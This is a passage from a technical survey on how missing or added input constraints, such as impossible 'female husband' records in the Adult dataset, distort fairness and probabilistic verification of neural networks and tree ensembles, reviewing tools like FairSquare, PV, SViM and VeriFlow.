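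Athavale and colleagues' network for German Credit passed the fairness check for both gender and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5, in under 12 seconds each. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the check covers practically every applicant. But the network was only 71% accurate, and approving everyone would be right 70% of the time. A network that gives nearly everyone the same answer will rarely treat two versions of a person differently. Athavale and colleagues mention a related weakness, that a network with low confidence everywhere passes vacuously.

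### Three ways to treat an impossible counterpart

Suppose the verifier considers a married man whom Adult records as "Husband". It changes his sex to Female and leaves the rest alone. The counterpart is a female husband, which the rule "husbands are male" forbids. With $\xi$ for the input constraints, as before, there are three things an analyst can do about this:

1. Require both records to be valid, by adding $\xi(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \xi(\mathbf{x}')$ to the query.
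2. Require only the first record to be valid, by adding $\xi(\mathbf{x})$.
3. Require both to be valid but let linked features change too, so that a husband's counterpart is a wife. In the one-hot encoding, this replaces the condition that the relationship features are equal with $\text{Husband}' = \text{Wife}$ and $\text{Wife}' = \text{Husband}$, and leaves the other four roles as they were.

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Each record has a sex, male or female, and a role, Husband, Wife or Not-in-family. Husbands must be male and wives must be female, so four of the six combinations are valid. Each row below lists the records for which a model predicts a low income, and the model predicts a high income for all others.

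| Low income predicted for | Both valid | First valid | Linked change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are Not-in-family | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone coded Wife | Proof | Proof | Fails |
| Women coded Husband or Wife | Proof | Fails | Fails |
| Female husbands only | Proof | Fails | Proof |

If both records must be valid, the only pair left to check is the man and the woman who are Not-in-family. Husbands and wives, who make up about 45% of the people in the real Adult data, have no valid counterpart, so the proof is vacuous for them. This requirement rules out spurious counterexamples, but it also misses all discrimination between married men and married women, including the blatant example in the third row.

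Requiring only the first record to be valid brings married people back into the check. In the third row, the verifier returns a male husband with a high prediction and a female husband with a low one. The second record is invalid, but the pair still reveals a real fault, since this model gives every wife a low prediction because she is female. In the fourth row, the verifier returns the same pair, but here it is spurious because the model treats all four valid records alike. The analyst therefore can't tell from the pair alone which of the two models was checked. If the exceptions that Platzer and Krchova found in Adult are real households, the fourth row also shows a real fault, which the other two choices miss.

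This choice also fails to flag the model in the second row, which doesn't use the sex column. That model gives wives a low prediction because they are coded Wife, so a "male wife" would get the same prediction.

Letting linked features change catches that model, because it compares husbands with wives. Both records in each counterexample are valid, so no counterexample is spurious in the strict sense, but a link that is too loose can still cause false alarms. If the counterpart may take any valid role, for example, a husband can be compared with a single woman, and a model that ignores sex but predicts higher incomes for married people fails the test. Leaving out a link can instead cause the verifier to miss unfairness. If the model disadvantages women through their occupations but occupation is not listed as linked to sex, the verifier never checks the relevant pairs.

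The second and third choices both check every pair that the first checks, so a proof under either implies a proof under the first. No such relation holds between the second and third choices, which give opposite results in the second and fourth rows of the table. An analyst who can do two runs should therefore use both the second and third choices.

The order of the records in a pair matters only when there is a confidence threshold. If only the first record must be valid, the threshold applies to the network's confidence about the real person, not about the impossible counterpart, which seems right. If neither record has to be valid, one very confident prediction for an impossible record, such as a female husband, can raise the threshold for everyone.

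### The input domains that fairness verifiers use

Most published fairness verifiers make none of these three choices because they have no $\xi$. Biswas and Rajan give each feature a lowest and a highest value, taken from the training data; for weekly working hours in Adult, the range is 1 to 100. They also offer "targeted" fairness, which lets a developer check only, for example, salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. They describe a target as a set of arbitrary linear constraints, which could express the rule "husbands are male". But the formula that follows contains only one interval per feature, and the resulting box cannot express that rule.

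Athavale and colleagues distinguish categorical features from real-valued ones and set a tolerance for each feature, but they state no rules relating one feature to another. Kresse and colleagues require only that one-hot and thermometer codes be valid.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, start from a box too, but use bounds instead of a solver. Their program computes one range for the network's output over all the women in the box and another over all the men. If both ranges are above the decision threshold, or both below, every pair in the box gets equal treatment. If one is above and the other below, every pair gets unequal treatment. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again. In their example, a network scores job applicants on an interview mark from 1 to 5, gender, and up to five years of experience. The ranges for the whole box are inconclusive, but for applicants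 with marks of 4 or 5 both are positive, so those 12 pairs out of 30 are certified at once. (The program computes such percentages from the sizes of the boxes, and impossible people count in them like any others.)

Linked changes would be easy to add to this method because it calculates the two ranges separately. The first calculation could start from a box of husbands and the second from a box of wives, and the final comparison would stay the same.

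Work on building or repairing fair networks uses the same domains. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, train networks that are provably fair throughout training. They define the domain as $\mathbb{X} \times \mathbb{S}$, every combination of unprotected features with every combination of protected ones, so if it contains a husband and a woman, it also contains the female husband. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, adjust an existing network until it provably treats each of 100 chosen records like all its counterparts. A counterpart can have any other value of the protected feature, while its remaining features are fixed or vary within a tolerance, such as one hour of weekly work.

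These domains leave out true rules but add no false ones, so their proofs also hold when either or both records must be valid. The proofs do not cover linked changes. For example, a network that gives a low prediction to everyone coded Wife is individually fair on $\mathbb{X} \times \mathbb{S}$, and any of these methods could correctly certify it.

Failures are harder to interpret. Zhang and Sun report that Biswas and Rajan's verifier showed 19 of 25 networks to be unfair and left the other six undecided. A single pair anywhere in the domain is enough for a network to fail, even if that pair is impossible. The 19 networks may well discriminate against real people, but we can't conclude that from the count without checking the counterexamples against the rules.

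Repair can also reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues repaired an Adult network for gender fairness, its accuracy fell from 85.24% to 82.50%. If the network uses the relationship column, some of that loss may have come from making it treat female husbands the same as male ones.

### What the DICE paper concedes

Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* that impossible counterparts distort their results. Their program, DICE, searches for discrimination without trying to prove its absence. For each person in Adult, it generates 90 versions, one for every combination of two sexes, five races and nine age groups, and groups them by the network's output. More groups indicate more severe discrimination.

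In 15 minutes on the Adult dataset, DICE found about 79,000 cases of discrimination by sex and 112,000 by age. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that some changes to protected features produce unrealistic people, which leads to false positives and overstates discrimination. They don't estimate by how much. The severity score can also be distorted, because an impossible version of a person adds a group if the model's output for it is unusual.

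To fix this, they propose supplying rules from the subject area, such as that nobody below a certain age is married. So far they apply only what they call common-sense constraints, such as a valid range for age. That range again limits a single feature, whereas the marriage rule connects a protected feature to an unprotected one, which is what is needed here. Applying the rule to every version of a valid person amounts to requiring both records to be valid, so it has the blind spot described above. The rule also has exceptions unless the age is set very low, since some 17-year-olds are married.

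### Does the counterpart have to be a person?

If a man in Adult had been born a woman, his occupation, weekly hours and marital status might also have been different. Editing only the sex column therefore doesn't describe what would have happened to him, even when the edited record breaks no rule. Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi (2022), who present another fairness verifier in *FETA*, concede that their definition ignores relationships among features. They suggest *counterfactual fairness* as an alternative, which relies on a causal model of how the features influence one another. One estimates the person's unobserved background from the record, changes the protected feature, recalculates everything it influences, and compares the two decisions.

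Counterfactual fairness applies the linked-change option to every feature, which requires far more assumptions. It is easy to defend the assumption that a husband's counterpart is a wife, but harder to defend an estimate of how many hours a particular man would work if he were a woman. A proof that relies on a wrong estimate has the same defect as one that relies on a false rule. Kim and colleagues describe the simple test as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness, but that is accurate only if the protected feature influences nothing else in the record.

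Mohammadi and colleagues partly address this by letting several features change together. In their version of Adult, built from newly reconstructed data, these features are age, marital status, race, native country and sex, which gives more than 212,000 combinations per person. All other columns stay fixed, so the counterparts of someone with a doctorate include 17-year-olds with doctorates. Under this definition, 89% of the test records had a counterpart with a different prediction. To guarantee fairness, the program then gives everyone the majority prediction among their counterparts, including the impossible ones. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 73.2%, though retraining the network before this step recovered most of the loss.

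The reply to the causal objection is that the test checks whether the model uses the sex field, given everything else on this applicant's form, and not what would have happened to the man. The second record is only a test input, like those used for any other software, and need not describe anyone. On this view, it is natural to require only the first record to be valid, since the question concerns decisions about real applicants.

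The reply is good, but it limits what a proof shows. A model can pass by never using the field and still penalise everyone coded Wife. Mohammadi and colleagues trained such a "blind" model, which reached 78.9% accuracy, against 79.5% for their own fair model on the same data. The reply also doesn't explain why it would matter if a model used the field only for female husbands, if there are none.

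Actual complaints can be closer to the linked comparison. Mohammadi and colleagues motivate their work with a couple who shared all their bank accounts and assets but received different credit limits on the credit card Apple launched in 2019. The Adult dataset would code these two people as Husband and Wife, so a verifier that holds the relationship column fixed would never compare them.

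## Rules inside probability and counting guarantees

A pairwise fairness check fails on a single bad pair, however rare such people are. *Group fairness* compares rates instead. In its most common form, demographic parity, a lender has to approve women at nearly the same rate as men:

$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{man})} \;\ge\; \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is often 0.8. A rate depends on how common each kind of record is, so the verifier needs a *population model*, which is a probability distribution over records. A table of past applicants could serve as one, but the guarantee would then cover only those applicants. Researchers usually fit a smoother distribution to the table, and that distribution can give some probability to records that cannot occur.

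Those impossible records do more harm here than in a proof about all inputs. Suppose 40% of people are coded Husband, and the population model treats relationship and sex as independent. A model that approves every Husband and nobody else then approves 40% of the men and 40% of the women, so the ratio of the two approval rates is 1 and a verifier will prove the model fair. Under the rule that husbands are male, the same model approves no women.

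Leaving out the rule can also make a model fail when it should pass. The earlier model that penalises women and husbands separately gives a low prediction only to female husbands. They make up 40% of the women in the independent population, so the ratio is 0.6 and the model fails. The rule excludes them, which raises the ratio to 1. A proof about all inputs stays valid when a true rule is left out, but a proof about rates can become wrong, because impossible records count towards the rates.

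### FairSquare and its three populations

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, a verifier for group fairness. Its population model is a short program that generates people by drawing random numbers. FairSquare combines this program and the decision model into one formula over the random draws. The draws that produce, say, an approved woman form a region, and the verifier needs the probability of that region.

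The region often has slanted edges, which make its probability hard to compute. A box is easy, because the draws are independent and its probability is a product of one interval probability per draw. FairSquare therefore works as follows:

1. Ask an SMT solver for a box that lies entirely inside the region.
2. Add the box's probability to a running total, which is always a lower bound.
3. Forbid any overlap with that box and ask for another.
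4. Do the same for the draws outside the region, which gives an upper bound.
5. Stop when the bounds place the fairness ratio clearly above or below the threshold, here 0.85.

Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the exact probability. To save time, they approximate each bell curve with a step function and direct the solver towards boxes with high probability.

They tested 13 models that predict income from Adult's features, each with three populations. The first population draws every feature independently. The second is a *Bayesian network*, where one feature's distribution can depend on the values of others. It draws a person's sex, then a capital gain from a bell curve that depends on sex, then age and education from curves that depend on whether the capital gain is above a threshold. The third is the same network with the added rule that education may not exceed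 age.

FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits and found 21 fair and 11 unfair. The table gives some of the verdicts, with total times in seconds.

| Model | Independent | Bayesian network | Network with education rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 4 tests | Fair, 1.8 | Unfair, 3.1 | Unfair, 8.8 |
| Decision tree, 14 tests | Fair, 5.6 | Fair, 63.7 | Fair, 164.5 |
| Decision tree, 44 tests | Fair, 73.3 | Unfair, 273.2 | Unfair, 706.4 |
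| Linear model, 5 features | Fair, 9.8 | Unfair, 18.5 | No verdict |
| Neural network, 2 inputs, 1 hidden unit | Fair, 22.4 | Fair, 459.5 | Fair, 140.1 |
| Neural network, 3 inputs, 2 hidden units | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

(The paper's text describes the 44-test tree as undecided for the plain network, but its table and its totals count the tree as unfair.)

Every model with a verdict was fair in the independent population, where sex has no connection to any other feature. In the Bayesian network population, three of the four original decision trees were unfair. None of them uses sex as an input, but they use features whose distributions differ between men and women. Albarghouthi and colleagues altered one unfair tree so that it reverses a low-salary decision for a woman 15% of the time. The altered tree was fair in all three populations, and its accuracy fell from 79% to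 76%.

The education rule, by contrast, changed no verdict among the ten models that have one both with and without it. The decision trees and linear models took between 2.4 and 5.1 times as long with the rule, and the linear model with five features no longer got a verdict. The rule compares two features, so it adds a slanted edge to the region, and boxes fit slanted edges badly.

### What the education rule repairs

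The population program in Appendix C of the paper sets a person's age equal to their education when their education exceeds their age. With the bell curves in that listing, this happens to about 2% of people.

The rule excludes nobody in Adult, where every age is higher than every education code. It only corrects errors that the bell curves introduce. The curves give about 6% of simulated people an age below 17, the minimum in Adult, and about one in 400 a negative age. If a simulated five-year-old has education code 9, which means high-school graduate, the rule raises the age to nine and leaves the code unchanged.

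Changing 2% of a population can move an approval rate by at most about two percentage points. A shift that size could change a verdict if approvals are rare or the ratio is close to the threshold, but it is not surprising that ten verdicts stayed the same.

Capital gain has a bigger problem, which the education rule does not fix. Its distributions are so wide that about 45% of women and 44% of men have a negative capital gain, even though the population program has a separate variable for capital losses.

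### Repair and conditioning

There are two ways to remove impossible records from a population. *Repair* changes each one into a valid record, as FairSquare's program does. *Conditioning* discards them and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. The resulting populations can differ considerably.

Suppose age and education each take the values 1 to 4, independently and with equal probability, and education may not exceed age. Of the 16 combinations, ten are valid. Either lowering education to match age or raising age to match education repairs the other six.

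| Treatment | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education to age | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Raise age to education | 1/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 7/16 |
| Conditioning | 1/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 |

Lowering education does not change age, so age 1 keeps its probability of 1/4. Conditioning removes three of the four combinations with age 1 and keeps the one with education 1, so age 1 appears in only one of the ten valid combinations.

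This can change a fairness verdict. Suppose a lender approves everyone aged 2 or over, all the men are at least 2, and the women follow the distribution above. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 0.75 if education is lowered, 0.94 if age is raised and 0.90 after conditioning. At a threshold of 0.85, the lender is unfair in the first population and fair in the other two, even though all three satisfy the same rule.

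The right treatment depends on where the impossible records come from. For Lending Club's instalments, it makes sense to draw the loan amount, rate and term and then compute the instalment, as the lender does. With continuous distributions, conditioning on the formula would need a tolerance, because the probability of drawing exactly the right instalment is zero.

For the education rule, the impossible records are errors in the fitted curves, and conditioning is easier to defend than repair because it preserves the relative frequencies of all valid records. Repair makes education equal age for 2% of the population, although nobody in the Adult dataset has equal values.

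### A faster verifier for the same problems

Boetius and colleagues ran FairSquare's neural network problems on their own verifier, PV. They describe the education rule as lowering education to age, and they reproduce it with a layer in front of the network that computes

$$\text{edu}' = \min(\text{edu},\, \text{age})$$

and leaves the other inputs unchanged. This is the opposite repair to the one in FairSquare's listing, which raises age. If FairSquare ran the listed program, the two tools checked slightly different populations in these cases.

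PV also covers the input space with boxes, but it finds them by branch and bound with linear bounds instead of a solver. PV adds a box's probability to the lower bound on the overall probability if the linear bounds prove that the property holds throughout the box, and subtracts it from the upper bound if they prove that the property fails throughout. It processes the most probable boxes first and can process many in parallel.

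The comparison used three small networks, three populations and two definitions of fairness, one of which counts only people aged at least 18. PV found all 18 combinations fair, taking at most 56 seconds on each. FairSquare, on the same computer, left four unsolved after 15 minutes. On the 14 that both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in PV's sums of probabilities, so the soundness proof does not strictly cover the software.

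They handle linear rules in general by conditioning. With the rules written as $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{b}$, the probability that a property holds for a valid record is

$$P(\text{property} \mid \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{b}) = \frac{P(\text{property and } \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{b})}{P(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{b})}.$$

PV bounds the numerator and denominator separately over an ordinary box that contains all the valid records. If the numerator lies between 0.50 and 0.51 and the denominator between 0.97 and 0.98, their ratio lies between 0.510 and 0.526. For group fairness, the analyst adds the rules to both groups' approval rates.

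The denominator must not be zero, and Boetius and colleagues recommend checking this first with the same bounding procedure. Contradictory rules would make a proof about all inputs vacuous, but here they lead to a division by zero, which is harder to overlook.

### Realistic ranges change the verdicts

Boetius and colleagues then repeated the experiment with bell curves cut off at realistic limits, to exclude values such as negative ages. The network with three inputs, previously fair in all three populations, became unfair by demographic parity in both Bayesian networks. Among people aged at least 18, it became unfair in the plain Bayesian network. For the Bayesian network with the education rule, PV reached no verdict within 15 minutes, though it had taken only 56 seconds without the limits. All other verdicts stayed the same.

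So limits on single features changed verdicts, but the rule relating two features had changed none in FairSquare's tests. The affected network is the only one of the three that takes capital gain as an input. If capital gain's realistic range starts at zero, the limit removes nearly half of the simulated people, while the education rule affects 2%. That would explain the difference, though the experiment does not separate the effect of each limit.

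Boetius and colleagues also built a harder test from the newer census records of Ding and colleagues, using one to eight features and a Bayesian network fitted to the data. The features are all discrete, so one could in principle run the model on every combination of values. There are 38,000 combinations with four features and 2.4 billion with eight. PV took less than 30 minutes with up to seven features but more than an hour with eight. With four features, the size of the neural network had little effect on the running time, even up to 10,000 units in one layer.

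### Integrating over logical formulas

A verifier that works with boxes needs many small ones along a slanted rule. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, compute probabilities over slanted regions directly. *Weighted model integration* starts from a formula $\Delta$ made of true/false variables and linear inequalities, and a weight function $w$ that gives the relative probability of each point. The solver goes through every consistent way $\mu$ of making the formula's conditions true or false. Each $\mu$ leaves a region with flat sides, and the solver integrates the weight over it and adds up the results:

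$$\text{WMI}(\Delta, w) = \sum_{\mu} \int_{\mu} w_{\mu}(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}.$$

Dividing one such sum by another gives a conditional probability.

For example, let age $a$ and years of schooling $e$, both in hundreds of years, be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let 10% of people have a doctorate, whatever their age. The rules are $e \le a$ and a minimum age of 24 for a doctorate. For people without a doctorate, the valid region is a triangle with area 0.5. For people with one, the triangle loses its tip below $a = 0.24$, which leaves 0.4712. The total is

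$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.4712 = 0.49712,$$

and the share of valid people with a doctorate is $0.04712 / 0.49712$, or about 9.5%. The calculation handles a category, a number and a rule connecting them, without approximating the triangle by boxes.

The weight is zero wherever a formula called the *support* is false, so input constraints naturally belong in that formula. Morettin and colleagues note that the support is typically only a box, set by the user or inferred from the training data, although earlier work has used more complex constraints. The conditions must be linear, so the support cannot include the instalment formula, but it could include the upper and lower limits for narrow bands of interest rates.

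Morettin and colleagues' main example is an income classifier inspired by the Adult dataset. It uses weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage to predict whether a person earns more than \$35,000. The data are synthetic, so they could produce one version in which women receive lower hourly wages and another in which they do not. They fitted a tree-shaped population model to 10,000 people and trained a neural network with two layers of eight units on another 10,000. The network reached 90% accuracy with both versions.

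They then computed exact probabilities for several properties during training:

- *Demographic parity.* On the biased data, the ratio fell sharply as accuracy improved, although the network never reads sex.
- *Robustness to exaggeration.* This is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a person overstates their experience by up to 15 years. The network trained on unbiased data was the less robust of the two.
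- *Monotonicity.* A higher value of any of the three features should never lower the predicted income. The network trained on unbiased data violated this about 20% of the time for one feature. (The text names hourly wage, but a figure caption names weekly hours.)

For monotonicity, Morettin and colleagues replaced the population model with a uniform distribution, because the property should hold for everyone. The 20% is therefore a share of the possible inputs, not of the population.

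The method does not yet scale beyond very simple models. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs or tree tests, and integrating over a region gets harder as features are added. For both random forests and neural networks, Morettin and colleagues reduce the number of regions by using bounds to find conditions that are always true or always false. Their verifier also splits the problem into up to 16 parts and stops once the solved parts are enough to reach the required probability.

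### Counting records in tree ensembles

When every record has the same weight, a probability is one count divided by another. Counting can be slow. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took almost nine hours to find that 1.43% of inputs violated a safety property. Boetius and colleagues took an hour on a less powerful computer to place the figure between 1.12% and 1.75%.

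BoxQTE (2025) and XCount (2026) are counting methods for tree ensembles. Trees suit counting because each combination of leaves, one per tree, is a box with a single prediction. In principle, a program can list these boxes and keep those where the property fails. The number of records in a box is the product of the number of values each feature can take there, and adding these products over the kept boxes gives the number of failures.

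When a rule links two features, multiplying their numbers of possible values no longer gives the number of permitted combinations. The earlier box around a borrower with 9 open accounts out of 10 allows 7 to 11 open accounts and 8 to 12 total accounts. That makes 25 pairs, but only 19 satisfy the rule that open accounts never exceed total accounts. To get 19, the program has to count the permitted values of one feature separately for each value of the other.

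If it counts all 25 pairs instead, the share of failures can come out too high or too low:

| The property fails for borrowers with | Share of all 25 pairs | Share of the 19 valid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open accounts | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| 12 total accounts | 20.0% | 26.3% |

Five pairs fail in each row. In the first row, three of the five are impossible, and counting them inflates the share of failures. In the second row, all five are valid, and the six impossible pairs add only to the total, which lowers the share.

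The second kind of error can hide almost any fault when most combinations are impossible. In the Adult dataset, the education label and education number form 256 pairs, of which 16 are valid. A model that fails on only the 16 valid pairs fails on 6.25% of all pairs. A verifier could correctly prove that this model fails on less than 10% of all pairs, although it fails for every real person.

The number of failures is safer than the share, because a missing rule can only add failures, never remove them. Dividing all the failures by the number of *valid* records therefore gives an upper limit on the true share. For Adult's education pairs, this limit is 16 out of 16, or 100%. For the borrowers with 11 open accounts, it is 5 out of 19, or 26.3%, which is well above the true 10.5% but cannot lead to a false proof. The same works for probabilities:

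$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{valid}) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{valid})}.$$

The denominator doesn't depend on the model, so an analyst can compute it once and reuse it for every model with the same population. In FairSquare's Bayesian network, the education rule excludes about 2% of people, so dividing a 10% failure rate by 0.98 would give an upper limit of 10.2%.

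## Staying close to the data instead of stating rules

Experts rarely have time to write down every rule about a table, and programs that mine rules also produce false ones. Some researchers therefore leave the rules out and search for counterexamples that resemble the training data, assuming that a record close to many real ones can probably occur. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision tree ensembles, a common type of model in banking.

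### The sensitivity question

An ensemble is *sensitive* to a set of features $F$ if changing only those features can change its prediction. If $F$ contains only sex, this is the failure that an individual fairness check looks for. Varshney and colleagues also require the change to be large. With $p(\mathbf{x})$ for the predicted probability of, say, a high income, they look for two records such that

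$$x_i = x'_i \;\text{ for every } i \notin F, \qquad p(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0.5 + g, \qquad p(\mathbf{x}') \le 0.5 - g.$$

With a gap $g$ of 0.2, the probability has to fall from at least 70% to at most 30%. (The experiments use gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which make no sense as probabilities in this formula. They presumably refer to the score before its conversion to a probability, where they correspond to about 62%, 73% and 82%.)

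The question is NP-hard even if every tree has only one test. To prove this, Varshney and colleagues take a list of whole numbers and a target $k$. Each number gets its own yes/no feature and a tree that adds the number to the score if the feature is yes. One more tree adds $-k + 0.5$ or $-k - 0.5$, depending on the sensitive feature. Changing the sensitive feature can change the sign of the total only if the numbers whose features are yes add up to exactly $k$. Deciding whether any selection of the numbers does so is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

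Their program, SViM, writes two copies of the ensemble into a mixed-integer program, one for each record. If no test on the way to a leaf involves a feature in $F$, then either both records reach that leaf or neither does. Such leaves add the same amount to both scores, so the solver can ignore them when it compares the scores, and this accounts for much of SViM's speed. Varshney and colleagues prove that the conditions they add to do this remove no solutions.

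### How the search stays near the data

SViM uses two measures of closeness. One starts from the trees' thresholds, which cut each feature's range into intervals. For each interval, the program computes $\pi_i$, the share of training records whose value of feature $i$ lies there. Multiplying a record's shares gives its likelihood score, and the solver looks for the pair with the highest product of scores. Since a mixed-integer solver needs sums, it maximises the logarithm instead:

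$$\sum_i \big(\log \pi_i(x_i) + \log \pi_i(x'_i)\big).$$

This score treats the features as independent, and Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when features depend strongly on one another. Their other measure therefore uses combinations of features. An SMT solver finds a *cavity*, a box over at most three features that contains no training record, and makes it as large as the trees' thresholds allow. The main program then excludes that box from its search. SViM repeats this for up to 1,500 boxes, in effect mining rules that have no exceptions in the table.

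### Sizes, times and distances

The experiments cover 36 ensembles. The paper's summary mentions ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, but no model has both that many trees and that depth. The 800-tree models predict German credit risk and have an average depth of 4 or 5, while the models of depth 8 have 60 trees.

For ensembles with two classes, Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 queries, each about one feature of one model at one gap. SViM finished all of them within the one-hour limit. The older mixed-integer encoding from *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* timed out on 153, and the program that Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) built for the same question in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* timed out on 205. On queries that took at least a second, SViM was on average about eight times as fast as the older encoding and five times as fast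 as the 2025 program. With more than two classes, it was about 15 times as fast as the older encoding. For one clothing-image model with 100 trees and ten classes, SViM averaged 119 seconds and the older encoding 5,668, counting each timeout as two hours. These comparisons appear to measure SViM's encoding alone, without the two additions that keep the search near the data.

To test those additions, Varshney and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from the counterexample to the nearest record in the data, leaving out the features in $F$.

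| Search | Mean distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.57 |
| Cavities excluded | 0.31 |
| Likelihood score maximised | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

With both measures, the counterexample was closer to the data than the one from the ordinary search in about 86% of cases and farther away in 12%. The ordinary search may be a weak baseline, because SViM's standard objective maximises the difference between the two scores, which favours extreme inputs.

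For sensitivity to sex on the Adult dataset, the ordinary search returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has a capital gain of \$10,585 and a capital loss of \$3,142. The distance was 0.99. With both measures, SViM returned a self-employed 46-year-old who works 50 hours a week and has no capital gains or losses, and the distance fell to 0.11.

### Likely records that cannot exist

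The second pair is nine times closer to the data, but it breaks one more rule. Its two records are a male and a female "Husband", both with a doctorate but education number 13, the code for a bachelor's degree. The 86-year-old, a high-school graduate with education number 16, breaks only the education rule.

For example, suppose a table has 1,000 people in roughly the proportions of the Adult dataset: 400 male husbands, 50 female wives, and 270 men and 280 women in other roles. Men make up 67% of the table and husbands 40%, so the likelihood score of a male husband is $0.67 \times 0.40 = 0.268$.

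| Record | People in the table | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Man, other role | 270 | 0.369 |
| Man, Husband | 400 | 0.268 |
| Woman, other role | 280 | 0.182 |
| Woman, Husband | 0 | 0.132 |
| Man, Wife | 0 | 0.034 |
| Woman, Wife | 50 | 0.017 |

A female husband scores eight times as high as a female wife, although the table has 50 female wives and no female husbands. Varshney and colleagues mention that one could also require a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.05 for each record, the search would include female husbands and leave out every wife, so a model that fails only for wives would pass.

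Distance to the data has the same weakness. A record of a female husband differs from 400 real records in only one feature, which is as close as a new record can get, while the record of a real 90-year-old who works full time may be far from all the others.

One could replace the product with the actual frequency of each combination, which is zero for female husbands and 5% for wives. That works with two features. With Adult's 14 features, most possible combinations never appear in the table, so a frequency of zero no longer shows that a combination is impossible. Smoothing gives the missing combinations a nonzero frequency, but that includes some impossible ones.

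Cavities do better here because the box of female husbands is empty, so SViM can exclude it. But like other mined rules that allow no exceptions, cavities keep an impossible record in the search if a single clerical error put it in the table, and they exclude any real kind of household that is missing from the table. If Adult's four exceptions include a female husband in the training data, that would explain the published pair.

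The published records may also be less realistic than other inputs with the same fault. The distance is measured from the data to a region of inputs that reach the same leaves, and the solver returns one pair from that region. In the pair for sensitivity to age, at a distance of 0.019, both records are female husbands, but the nearest training record is a male husband. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a difference in sex alone would add 1 to the distance. The region therefore probably contains men too, and the model may have the same fault for a valid record. Adding the known rules to the mixed-integer program would make the solver return that record instead.

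### Letting a second network define the inputs

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) earlier proposed a more general way to avoid writing rules in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their motivating example is a car that must brake whenever its camera shows a stop sign. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a second network, called a *specification network*, to recognise one and use its output in the property to be verified: if the specification network detects a stop sign, the network controlling the car must brake.

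To restrict a proof to typical inputs, they use an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It usually copies inputs like its training data well and strange ones badly. With $r(\mathbf{x})$ for the copy, the verifier looks for an input that satisfies

$$\|\mathbf{x} - r(\mathbf{x})\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{property}(\mathbf{x}).$$

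The autoencoder's copying error replaces the input constraint $\xi(\mathbf{x})$. A solver needs no new theory, since the autoencoder only adds more units to encode. Xie and colleagues built their prototype by extending the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once.

Xie and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and traffic signs, shrunk to 14 by 14 and 16 by 16 pixels. The property that used an autoencoder was that the classifier is confident about every typical image. For this property, each of the two networks had one hidden layer of ten units, and the verifier found a counterexample each time. The digit counterexamples they show resemble the training images. Without the autoencoder, Marabou often returned random noise, and they found no counterexample that looked close to the dataset.

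None of their tests used tabular data. Like the likelihood score, an autoencoder for tables could accept impossible records and reject real ones. If its narrow layer is wide enough to copy sex and relationship separately, it will reproduce a record of a female husband without error. And because training minimises the average error, it may reproduce rare but real records badly. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the model under test, so that the two don't share systematic errors. But if both datasets came from the same kind of survey, the same groups would be rare in each.

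A copying error is also hard to interpret, because $\epsilon = 0.1$ doesn't tell anyone what share of people it covers. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, address this with a *flow model*, an invertible network that turns random noise into realistic inputs. They restrict its design so that it stretches space by the same factor everywhere. The most typical inputs then come from the noise closest to the origin, and the verifier can work as follows:

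1. Choose a share, such as the most typical 1%.
2. Compute the radius of the ball around the origin that contains this share of the noise.
3. Pass the ball through the flow model and then through the classifier, joined into one network.
4. Check the property on everything that comes out.

With a suitable noise distribution, the ball has flat sides, so linear arithmetic solvers can handle it. Joining the networks also avoids a limitation of the standard verification file formats, which can refer to only one network (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). On 10-by-10-pixel digits, two verifiers completed proofs within seconds for classifiers with up to 15 layers, though only on part of the 1% set. When Abu Zaid and colleagues enlarged the input set, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a case that the bound-based verifier ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds.

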